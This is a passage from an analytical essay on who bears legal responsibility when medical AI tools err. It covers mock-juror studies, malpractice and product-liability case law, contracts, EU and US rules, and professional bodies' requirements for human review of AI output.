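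The experiments support only part of the argument that doctors will be blamed whatever they choose. Participants heavily blamed doctors for rejecting AI advice that turned out to be right, but they were fairly forgiving of the cancer doctor who followed wrong advice, even when that meant a very high dose. If jurors think like these participants, a doctor's safest choice is usually to agree with the AI, which is still a serious problem.

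People respond differently when asked about AI in general. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81.1% of 524 respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI without questioning it. People may sincerely want doctors to question AI and still blame a particular doctor who questioned it and was wrong, because someone judging a vignette already knows that the AI was right.

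The Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge reports that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. These reactions were weaker if the doctor had worked closely with the AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* describes this as the doctor actively using the AI's input in an independent assessment, rather than lightly overseeing the AI or reviewing its output afterwards. Hospitals therefore have their own reason to keep doctors visibly involved.

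Patil and her co-authors want hospitals to take on more of the work of deciding when to trust AI. Hospitals could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, track which uses of AI go well or badly, share the results, and let doctors practice on simulated patients. These proposals are sensible, but none of the vignette studies tested whether a jury would judge a doctor less harshly for having followed such a checklist.

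### From mock jurors to real trials

Participants in these studies read a short text and answer alone. Real jurors would hear one expert explain why a competent radiologist would have trusted the flag and another argue the opposite. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how such testimony would change their results. It might change them a great deal, given how much a single error rate shifted opinions in Bernstein's experiment.

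Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the differences between conditions larger or smaller. Suppose juries of twelve were drawn at random from Bernstein's participants, and the side with a majority at the start always won. If 50% of individuals favored the brain-bleed patient, about 39% of juries would start with a majority for the patient. If 72.9% did, about 92% of juries would. The 23-point gap between individuals would become a gap of more than 50 points between juries. But discussion could shrink the gap, for example if one juror persuaded the others that software often raises false alarms.

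Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Many settle, and a judge can end a case early if the doctor indisputably followed the standard of care. A judge could easily do that for the cancer doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, whatever a jury might have thought. Still, both sides negotiate with a possible verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect how much a case settles for.

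In every vignette, the patient has already suffered harm. A doctor deciding what to do also has to consider how likely harm is. If the doctor is nearly certain the AI is wrong, overruling it may be safer even legally, because a patient who does well has no reason to sue.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Radiologists already have reason to worry about being sued. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and that payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025.

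Bernstein told Bettelheim that radiologists might respond to AI by ordering more follow-up scans and exams. In Penn State's account, his co-author Grayson Baird explains the incentive, saying that a radiologist who wrongly disagrees with AI will face that disagreement in court. Patients would then have to go through the extra tests and the anxiety they cause, and health costs would rise for everyone. This prediction is based on how mock jurors behaved, as the experiments didn't observe doctors at work.

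How much harm following up every flag would do depends on the software. If Stockholm's radiologists had followed up every Aidoc flag, they would have checked 39 patients who had no bleed and caught 17 bleeds that the first reader had missed. Many doctors would call that good medicine. With a test like the one in Berz's breast cancer example, where only about one flag in eleven is correct, most of the extra tests would go to healthy women.

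Besides undergoing extra tests, patients could miss out on treatment. In the stroke vignette, the treating doctor needed to know whether t-PA was safe. A radiologist who accepted a false flag to avoid a lawsuit could keep the drug from a patient who needed it.

Doctors could also protect themselves by not consulting AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2023) warned that a doctor who consults an AI tool in a very uncertain case and then departs from its recommendation may face legal risk if something goes wrong. Doctors who avoid AI for that reason would give up a second opinion when they most need one. Radiologists may not have this option, because in many hospitals the software checks scans automatically.

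## Who else can be made to pay, and should their share grow?

A radiologist has no say in whether to use software that the hospital runs automatically on every scan. The hospital chose the software and a company built it, so a harmed patient might reasonably want to sue either. In practice, the claim usually stays with whoever provided the care. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that health care providers are still the liable party in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). "Providers" includes hospitals as well as doctors.

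### When the hospital pays

A hospital can owe money for a doctor's mistake even if the hospital did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for harm that their staff negligently cause in the course of their work. If the radiologist who missed the bleed is an employee, the patient can collect from the hospital, but only after proving that the radiologist was negligent.

Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital doesn't automatically have to pay for a contractor's mistakes. The patient may still win a claim against the hospital under "apparent authority" if the hospital presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. An emergency patient, for example, can hardly be expected to ask who employs the radiologist.

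Vicarious liability doesn't help the patient if a competent radiologist would also have trusted the program. In that case no employee was negligent, and the program isn't an employee. The patient would have to rely on direct liability, by showing that the hospital itself was careless.

American hospitals have a duty to check doctors' competence before letting them practice there, and again every couple of years. A patient could argue that hospitals should check software the same way, by finding out who tested it, what errors it has made and whether it works on their own patients. A hospital that bought one of the two weaker bleeding detectors in the Stockholm comparison without considering alternatives might struggle to defend that choice. But courts usually ask what an average hospital would have done. If the average hospital trusts the vendor, this one might not be held liable, unless the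 court decides, as Judge Hand did about the tugboat's missing radio, that a common practice can still be negligent.

Courts have been wary of asking hospitals to do much more. They rarely require hospitals to supervise treatment decisions as doctors make them, and they probably won't require it for each AI recommendation. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court wouldn't hold the hospital strictly liable for a product the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants. One worry was that hospitals would repeat the FDA's work with far less data, and that patients would pay for it.

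That worry is weaker for diagnostic software because, unlike an implant, it can be tested on past patients' data. A hospital can run old scans through a program and count the misses, as the Stockholm researchers did.

### Why software fits product liability badly

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof that the company was careless. American courts recognize defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a bad weld on a ladder. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most disputes about software concern its design or warnings.

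Many courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it isn't a tangible object. They have also tended to see clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, as a service to a doctor who makes the decision. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe a non-medical case in which a court dismissed design claims partly because it held that algorithms aren't products.

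Even if software counts as a product, it is hard to say when it is defective. Aidoc missed 17 of the 176 bleeds in Stockholm, or about one in ten. The same program read every scan, so it would be strange to call it defective for those 17 patients and sound for the other 159. The company could reply that the software performed as described and that no detector on the market catches every bleed.

Most states therefore require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. An engineer can sketch a better guard for a saw, but it is much harder to say what a developer should have changed in a program that learned from thousands of examples. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more bleeds but also raise more false alarms, which the company could argue would harm other patients.

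A competing product might be the best evidence. If a hospital used one of the two weaker detectors, the patient could point to Aidoc, which missed far fewer bleeds. Running the patient's scan through Aidoc might show that the safer design would have made a difference. This would put pressure on companies with weaker products, but if the best product missed a patient's bleed, the patient would have no better product to compare it with.

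Claims about warnings face another obstacle, the "learned intermediary" doctrine. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices generally have to warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows both the product and the patient. If the doctor received an adequate warning, the patient usually can't sue the maker for failing to warn.

The doctrine makes sense for a drug, because a doctor who reads that a pill is dangerous for people with kidney disease can test the patient's kidneys. A warning that software "may miss some findings" is much less useful, because the doctor can only act on it by reading the whole scan as if the software didn't exist. A warning that the program often misses a particular kind of bleed, or that its developer never tested it on children, would help more. The doctrine fits triage software even worse, because no doctor stands between the software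 and the patient while a scan waits in the wrong place in the queue.

Federal law can also block claims under state law, which lawyers call preemption. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full premarket approval by the FDA blocks most claims that a device was unsafe. But nearly all AI devices have reached the market by an easier route, called 510(k), which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance leaves such claims largely intact, so preemption protects few AI developers.

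### What happened when patients sued over software

Mello and Guha, both at Stanford, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care. Some of the medical cases concerned software that manages care or equipment, including a claim that an Atlanta hospital hadn't updated the software on a surgical microscope. In others, clinicians had relied on software to make a decision. A third group involved software inside devices. In one, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error reprogramming an infusion pump.

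Patients often lost because they couldn't identify a specific flaw in the design. They had to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one. Courts also didn't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drop-down menu could decide a case about a neural network. We can't tell from the 51 decisions how often patients win, because claims that settle early, or that no lawyer will take, don't produce a judicial opinion.

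The alleged flaw in *Lowe v. Cerner* was easy to see. After operating on Michael Taylor at a Virginia hospital, a surgeon wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously. As Boranian (2022) explains on a blog about drug and device law, she chose "once" and "daily" from the menus in Cerner's ordering software, which defaulted to 10:00 each day. Taylor didn't get continuous monitoring and suffered brain damage. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), his grandmother settled her claims against the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sought another $50 million from Cerner.

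Cerner had a reasonable defense because its software had correctly displayed the 10:00 start time when the surgeon confirmed the order. A judge ruled for the company without a trial, but the appeal court reversed the ruling two to one. The majority held that a jury could find two design defects and that an injury can have more than one cause (Becker's Hospital Review, *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit*), so the surgeon's slip didn't automatically clear Cerner.

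The ruling let the case go to trial but didn't find Cerner liable. It is unpublished, according to vLex's *Lowe v. Cerner Corp*, so it isn't binding precedent in that circuit. Lowe's experts could also compare a menu with industry standards, while an expert testifying about a missed bleed may have nothing so concrete to criticize.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Supreme Court of Alabama, 2023), the family did worse against the developer. Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, went to a clinic for heart screening in August 2015. HeartWise's software wrongly classified him as "normal," and he died weeks later. According to testimony in the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), the software's report went to both the doctor and the patient without an independent doctor reviewing it first. The witness said that HeartWise left clinical judgment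 to the clinic.

Mello and Guha explain that the ordinary negligence claim against the developer failed because HeartWise's license left final decisions to the doctors and because the company wasn't a "healthcare provider" under Alabama law. The claim against the doctors could go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the software's result or reached the right answer themselves.

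Sampson never signed that license, but it helped determine whom his family could sue. This is troubling because any developer can easily add a sentence to its license leaving the final decision to doctors, even if they lack the time or information to disagree with the software.

Other courts have allowed negligence claims against medical software developers, so Mello and Guha expect the outcome to depend on the contract and the state. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, is more confident. He says in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may be true of AI in general, but the medical decisions so far don't show as clear a trend.

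### How contracts move the loss

Contracts can also determine who bears the loss after a patient wins. In an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover another's losses from legal claims. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a hospital because its software missed a bleed. If the vendor promised to indemnify the hospital for errors in the software's output, the hospital can recover the money from the vendor. If the hospital instead promised to indemnify the vendor, it bears the loss even if the patient sues the vendor and wins.

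The patient receives $1 million either way, as long as the defendant can pay, but the clause changes who has a financial reason to fix the software. If the vendor caps its promise at one year's license fee of, say, $50,000, the hospital still bears 95% of the loss.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate a split in which developers pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals pay for misuse or poor deployment. They also suggest requiring developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. The split is sensible, but some failures would involve both kinds of fault. If the software doesn't flag a bleed because its score is just below an alert threshold that the developer recommended and the hospital adjusted, each could say that the other should pay.

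A patient may have to wait while the parties argue over liability. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen, one of the three scholars who devised the migraine example, told reporters that the parties may blame one another and may already have contracts that reallocate liability. His colleague Michelle Mello said courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

Hospitals' bargaining power may also be shrinking. In early 2024, Mello and Guha described a buyer's market, with many AI developers competing for contracts. By October 2026, Anderson was describing a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI labs over who would control AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and who would be responsible for them. Hospitals can easily switch between small companies that sell bleeding detectors, but they have fewer alternatives for the most capable general models.

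Individual doctors have even less influence, since they usually take no part in negotiating the license. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a site for clinicians' writing, describes an arrangement in which the vendor disclaims responsibility, the health system deploys the tool, and the clinician reviews the output and signs.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further in making developers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so older software stays under the old rules.

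Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A patient doesn't have to propose a better design. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it can't pay the patient less because a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm. HeartWise's license would probably have helped it much less under these rules.

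Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, doubt that the definition of a defect works for diagnosis. They suggest that a company could describe a missed lesion as poor performance rather than a lack of safety. This view of safety seems too narrow, because missing an illness is one of the main ways a diagnostic program can hurt patients. A company would have a better defense if it had openly stated that its software misses one bleed in ten, because patients might then not be entitled to expect more.

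Better rules may not lead to many claims. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, or about 32 a year. Lawsuits over complex technology are expensive, so patients have often found it simpler to sue the doctor or hospital. Hospitals in Europe usually face claims under contract law, which typically presumes fault, so the hospital must prove that it took care.

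The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against doctors and hospitals will therefore still depend on national law, while suing a manufacturer will become easier across the EU.

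Those national differences can change the outcome of a case. In the head CT example, the chance that better software would have saved the patient was about 45%, too low to prove causation in the usual way. But Wei and colleagues point out that France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for a "loss of chance." A court there might award the patient part of the damages instead of nothing.

### The American Medical Association's plan

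On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

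Its guiding principle is to hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. For the head CT, this often gives a clear answer. The developer is best placed to discover that its program fails on certain bleeds, the hospital can avoid a badly designed queue, and the radiologist can look carefully at a flagged scan. It is less clear who should pay when several of them could have prevented the same injury.

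Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA represents doctors, who would pay less under this plan, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

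Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* reports that the AMA had earlier called for aligning liability and incentives when AI use is mandatory. This is the strongest part of the AMA's position, because a hospital that forces its radiologists to use a program should have to care whether it works. However, hospitals could avoid such a rule by calling a tool optional while giving radiologists so many scans that they can't keep up without it. To prevent this, a law would have to take account of working conditions as well as written policy.

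Compulsory insurance ensures that a start-up can pay a large claim, and insurers may charge less for safer products. At least one AI company, Doctronic, has already obtained malpractice insurance. But liability insurance pays only when the company is liable. In the Alabama case, a policy would have paid the family nothing on the negligence claim that the court dismissed.

The liability shield is the riskiest part. The AMA gives the example of an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results, which the doctor may have no way to verify. Blaming that doctor would be unfair, but a shield might also protect one who had good reason to doubt the software and followed it anyway.

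A model by Wei and colleagues helps to explain the danger that doctors will follow AI too readily when manufacturers share the liability. Suppose a doctor bears a loss of L for wrongly overruling the AI, but only a share of that loss, s, for wrongly following it, because the manufacturer pays the rest. If the AI has a probability p of being right, overruling it costs the doctor pL on average, while following it costs (1 − p)sL. Following the AI is cheaper for the doctor whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s).

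With no shield, s is 1, so the doctor should follow the AI when it is more likely than not to be right. If the manufacturer pays half, the threshold falls to 33%. With a complete shield it falls to zero, so a doctor who had examined the patient and thought the AI had only a 20% chance of being right would still be legally safer following it. Few doctors would knowingly do this, because they care about their patients as well as lawsuits, but a shield could affect close decisions. The mock-juror experiments suggest that doctors already have a legal reason to agree with AI, and a shield would give them another.

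The AMA could reply that using a tool "as intended" includes checking its output, so a radiologist who merely copied the software's answer would lose the shield. But then the shield would mostly protect doctors who had taken reasonable care, and they already have a good defense to a negligence claim. The shield might still spare them a long lawsuit or a jury that judged them with hindsight.

How well the shield protects doctors would depend largely on who defines the intended use. Vendors normally write the instructions for their own products. If those instructions require a doctor to independently verify every result, almost any doctor who followed a wrong result would have used the tool incorrectly. The shield would then have the same weakness that HeartWise's license exposed, because the developer's own wording would shift the claim back to the doctor.

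Patients have an even more basic reason to object. The AMA wants claims to go to manufacturers and vendors, and possibly to health systems that require AI, instead of to doctors. If a state passed the shield without making it easier to sue those companies, some patients would have nobody to collect from. In *Sampson*, a shield for the doctors could have ended the part of the case that was still going to trial. Legislators who want to protect doctors should first make sure patients have another defendant who can pay.

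The other parties would also prefer someone else to carry the burden. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, according to Bettelheim, because "black box" software makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes extra monitoring after a product goes on sale if the burden doesn't match the product's actual risk. AdvaMed's argument is about regulation, but it also affects liability, because patients will find it harder to prove that software was defective if nobody monitors it closely.

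### Assigning responsibility by the AI's role

A *Nature* article, *When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (2026), proposes a staging system based on how large a role AI has in a patient's care, to help identify who is responsible when care fails. If this were decided in advance, doctors, hospitals and developers would know what to insure, and patients would know where to begin a claim.

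But software can have a larger role in practice than its label indicates. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research suggesting that doctors judge most independently when AI gives a second reading, and are less likely to depart from its view when it reads first or filters the images. Two hospitals could describe the same program as "assistive" even if one hides its output until the radiologist has finished and the other shows it at the start. A staging system would have to measure what doctors see and when. Otherwise, vendors and hospitals would have a reason to choose the label that costs them least.

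Even when the AI's stage is identified correctly, it doesn't show what caused a particular injury. A triage program might leave a bleed in the ordinary queue because the developer trained it badly or because the hospital set the threshold too high. The AI's role is the same in both cases, but a different party should pay in each. Staging seems more useful for deciding whom to suspect first than for settling the claim.

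### Paying patients without proving fault

No-fault compensation would spare patients most of these arguments. Since 1974, New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, through a public scheme. Injured people there generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance can pay without proof of negligence when an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. The United States has a narrower program for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose.

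A similar scheme for medical AI could collect a small fee for every scan that software reads. More injured patients would be paid, and sooner, though each would probably get less than a successful lawsuit would bring. Doctors and companies might also be more willing to report errors if a report didn't help someone sue them.

A no-fault scheme still has to decide which injuries count. If a patient has a bleed after a fall and a program misses it, the fall caused the bleed and the program only failed to prevent the damage from getting worse. If the scheme paid for every missed finding, it would cover some that no doctor or machine could have caught. If it paid only for findings that an experienced specialist would have noticed, it would have to decide whether that specialist had AI, and which product, which would bring back some of the arguments about the standard of care.

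Incentives are the bigger problem. If every company paid the same fee, the maker of the weakest Stockholm detector would pay no more than Aidoc. The scheme could charge more for products with worse records, but only if it had reliable data on their errors, adjusted for how difficult each hospital's cases were. Without such data, the scheme would compensate patients more reliably but give companies less reason to improve.

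### Making the hospital answer for everything

A hospital could instead answer for all negligent care on its premises, including care by contractors and errors that involve AI, which lawyers call enterprise liability. The patient would have one defendant and wouldn't have to work out whether the radiologist, the software or the queue was to blame. England's National Health Service already does part of this, since its hospital trusts pay for their staff's negligence. Berz argues that legal responsibility must rest on institutional validation and explainability, not on statistical performance alone. That goes partway towards enterprise liability, but she still wants the clinician to be the accountable decision-maker.

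The Stockholm figures illustrate how paying a larger share might change a hospital's decisions. The first reader alone missed 24 bleeds. If radiologists accepted every correct flag, 7 misses would remain with Aidoc and 21 with either of the other products. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hospital pays for half of all missed bleeds today, or 12. If it had to pay for all of them after installing AI, it would pay for 7 with Aidoc but 21 with either of the others. Its share would double, but with Aidoc it would pay less than before, so it would have a strong reason to find out which software leaves the fewest misses.

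The hospital also controls the queue, the alert threshold and the number of scans each radiologist reads, and no other defendant can change all of these. If the hospital paid, doctors would have less reason to practice defensively, although they would still be accountable to their employer and their licensing board. For patients treated in hospitals, this is the most convincing of the proposals, because the hospital can prevent many kinds of error and usually has the money to compensate the patient.

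The argument is less convincing for errors inside the software, which a hospital can detect but can't repair. The hospital needs to be able to recover its losses from the developer, or the developer will have little reason to fix the errors. Large hospital systems may be able to negotiate that right. A small rural hospital that buys from a powerful AI company probably can't, so legislators would have to give it a right to recover that can't be waived in a license agreement.

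## What do medical regulators and legislatures require a human to do?

Regulators and legislatures can punish bad conduct without a successful lawsuit, and often even if no patient was harmed. A medical board can suspend or revoke a doctor's license, a state can fine a clinician or a company, and a legislature can ban a practice. A hospital that pays for every AI error can compensate the patient, but it has no license to practice medicine that a board could take away.

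### What licensing boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the association of the 70 boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds doctors who use AI answerable to their board for harm that results, because boards regulate doctors and not tools. A doctor who fails to apply human judgment to "any output of AI" violates their professional duties. Doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation, and should write down their reasons when they depart from one. They should also tell patients when and how they use AI, and get consent before using a tool in a patient's care.

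The FSMB policy goes further than malpractice law. In the migraine example, a doctor who prescribes what the AI recommends would not be liable for malpractice if the patient recovers. Under the policy, however, following the AI without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be." A board could therefore discipline a doctor for following good advice without a rationale. That is reasonable, since a doctor who follows the AI without thinking will eventually repeat one of its mistakes. But boards mostly act on complaints, and patients who recover rarely file them.

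The policy also makes disagreeing with AI slightly more work than agreeing. Doctors have to document how they used an AI result either way, but only a departure from it explicitly calls for a written reason. That reason should generally be that following the AI wouldn't have upheld the standard of care, which fits when a doctor spots a dangerous dose but fits less well when the AI recommended one of two equally acceptable drugs and the doctor chose the other.

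The FSMB doesn't rule out "black box" programs, whose workings nobody can fully follow, but it says the doctor should be able to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the program reached its output. A radiologist could do this by pointing to the bright patch that a bleeding detector outlined. If a program gives only a risk score, the doctor may have to guess how it was produced, and a plausible guess doesn't show that the score is right.

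States can adopt the policy, change it or ignore it, according to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024). Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, objected that the policy created a new duty and made doctors solely liable. A medical board decides about licenses, not compensation, but Ehrenfeld still had reason to worry because a patient's lawyer could cite the policy as evidence of the standard of care.

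A more serious weakness is that boards have power only over the people they license. The FSMB wants hospitals to train doctors on AI tools, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly. If a hospital does none of this, the board can still discipline only the doctor.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, has much shorter guidance. It holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* asks doctors to discuss the technology with patients, including its limitations and the alternatives, but has no specific rule about checking every output or recording why they followed one. Developers and employers remain responsible for their own work in creating, testing and updating the technology. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient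 care* is similar, and asks for consent to AI only in some situations. Broad principles like these don't go out of date with each new product, but doctors can't tell from them whether it is acceptable to skim an AI-drafted letter when they have many to check in a day.

Few cases have tested the GMC's approach. The GMC received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a British health care news service. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, one of which it has since closed. The UK nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in early 2026. The GMC received 13,465 complaints of all kinds in 2025, according to the law firm Keystone Law, so about one in 1,700 concerned AI. The number may be low because doctors are using AI well, or because patients don't know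 when doctors have used it.

### What doctors' associations want

Medical associations can't revoke a license, but they influence the bodies that can. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, has the strictest rule on review. WMA (2025) calls it "physician-in-the-loop" and requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care.

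Read literally, that would rule out the triage software from the head CT example, which reorders the queue before any doctor has looked at the scans. The WMA statement also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently "under human accountability," which is hard to reconcile with requiring a physician to review every output. The statement says that final responsibility must always lie with the physician, but that legal liability should not default to a single party. These positions are consistent only if responsibility and liability are treated as separate things.

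The WMA wants doctors to tell patients about AI's role where possible. It also wants hospitals to track AI recommendations against final decisions, which would show how often doctors disagree with a program. It doesn't ask doctors to write down a reason each time they follow or override AI, so the record wouldn't show why they disagreed.

In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies calling for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care and opposing AI as a substitute for physician review when insurers decide what to cover. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a denial, and wants AI review tools audited regularly. One resolution, quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), calls for laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician," which is a looser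 duty than checking everything the tools produce.

| | Must a doctor review every output? | Must someone tell the patient? | Must anyone document a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB, 2024 | Yes, by applying human judgment to any output | Yes, with consent beforehand | Yes for overriding AI; for following it, the doctor must be able to give one |
| GMC | No specific rule | Doctors should discuss AI with patients | No rule specific to AI |
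| WMA, 2025 | Yes, before the output shapes care | Yes, where possible | No, but hospitals should track recommendations against decisions |
| AMA, June 2026 | It calls for physician oversight, and for physician review of coverage decisions | Insurers should disclose how they used AI in a denial | Insurers should explain denials |

In November 2026 the AMA added a policy that AI may not be licensed as a physician. In a press release, the AMA also distinguished tools that support health care from the practice of medicine, and told readers not to call AI "doctor." Its report *AI and the Practice of Medicine* covers physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care. A resolution proposed that March, AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), had called for model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers." Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role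 in the age of AI*, reported that the AMA published a framework that August in which it insisted that doctors remain central to care.

There is a good argument for the AMA's position, since a license works partly because its holder has something to lose, and a program has no career or reputation. But the company behind the program does have something to lose. The FSMB had advised states in 2024 to re-examine how they define the "practice of medicine," and Kristi Kung, a health care lawyer, asked Payne whether this meant licensing AI so that boards could regulate products and their developers. If AI can't hold a license, a medical board that investigates an AI error can discipline only the doctor, which is awkward for the AMA because it also wants doctors to bear less of the liability. The AMA could answer that other agencies should police developers, but those agencies would need the power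 to do it.

In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft model guidelines for state boards. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will concentrate on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision.

### What state laws reserve for people

By the end of June 2025, 17 US states had passed laws on AI in health care, according to a Minnesota Medical Association task force (MMA, 2026). Four of these states protect a human role in quite different ways.

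Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may also use AI for administrative work, but they need the client's written consent before AI helps with a session they record or transcribe. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

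Under the Illinois law, a client who accepts general terms of use has not consented. But the law doesn't define review and approval as precisely as consent, so a therapist who glances at an AI treatment plan and clicks "approve" might comply.

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. AI can still sort requests, summarize records and suggest an answer. The law doesn't protect everyone in California, because state insurance rules generally can't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves.

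California also requires a clinic that sends patients clinical information written by generative AI to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The clinic therefore doesn't have to tell patients about the AI in the cases where they depend on the clinician having read the message carefully.

A 2025 Texas law lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis and treatment suggestions if they stay within their license, tell their patients and review every record created with AI. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. A doctor who checks that a note is accurate meets this requirement, even if the doctor never questioned the AI's suggested diagnosis. Violations of the law carry civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 each.

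Oregon prohibits AI from using the title "nurse" or related professional titles. This should help patients who might otherwise believe that a nurse is advising them. The rule does not reserve the work itself for nurses, since a company could offer the same program as a "care assistant."

The federal government may challenge these laws. The MMA task force notes that a presidential executive order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to take legal and other action against state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit could discourage other states from passing similar laws.

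### Europe's duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and the organization that uses it more than the individual professional. Makers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

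A hospital that uses such a system will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because many doctors can't switch off software that their hospital runs on every scan. The list doesn't mention time, although a regulator could reasonably count enough time as part of "support." Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

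The Act doesn't generally require a human to check each output. The exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. European legislators chose not to extend this requirement to medicine. A hospital could therefore comply while its radiologists looked at only some of the scans, provided the overseers could detect problems and step in.

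The postponed duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, including emergency triage and health insurance pricing. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, a group that included most diagnostic software under the Act as passed in 2024.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a program can depend on whether a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software from FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information and must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the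 recommendation.

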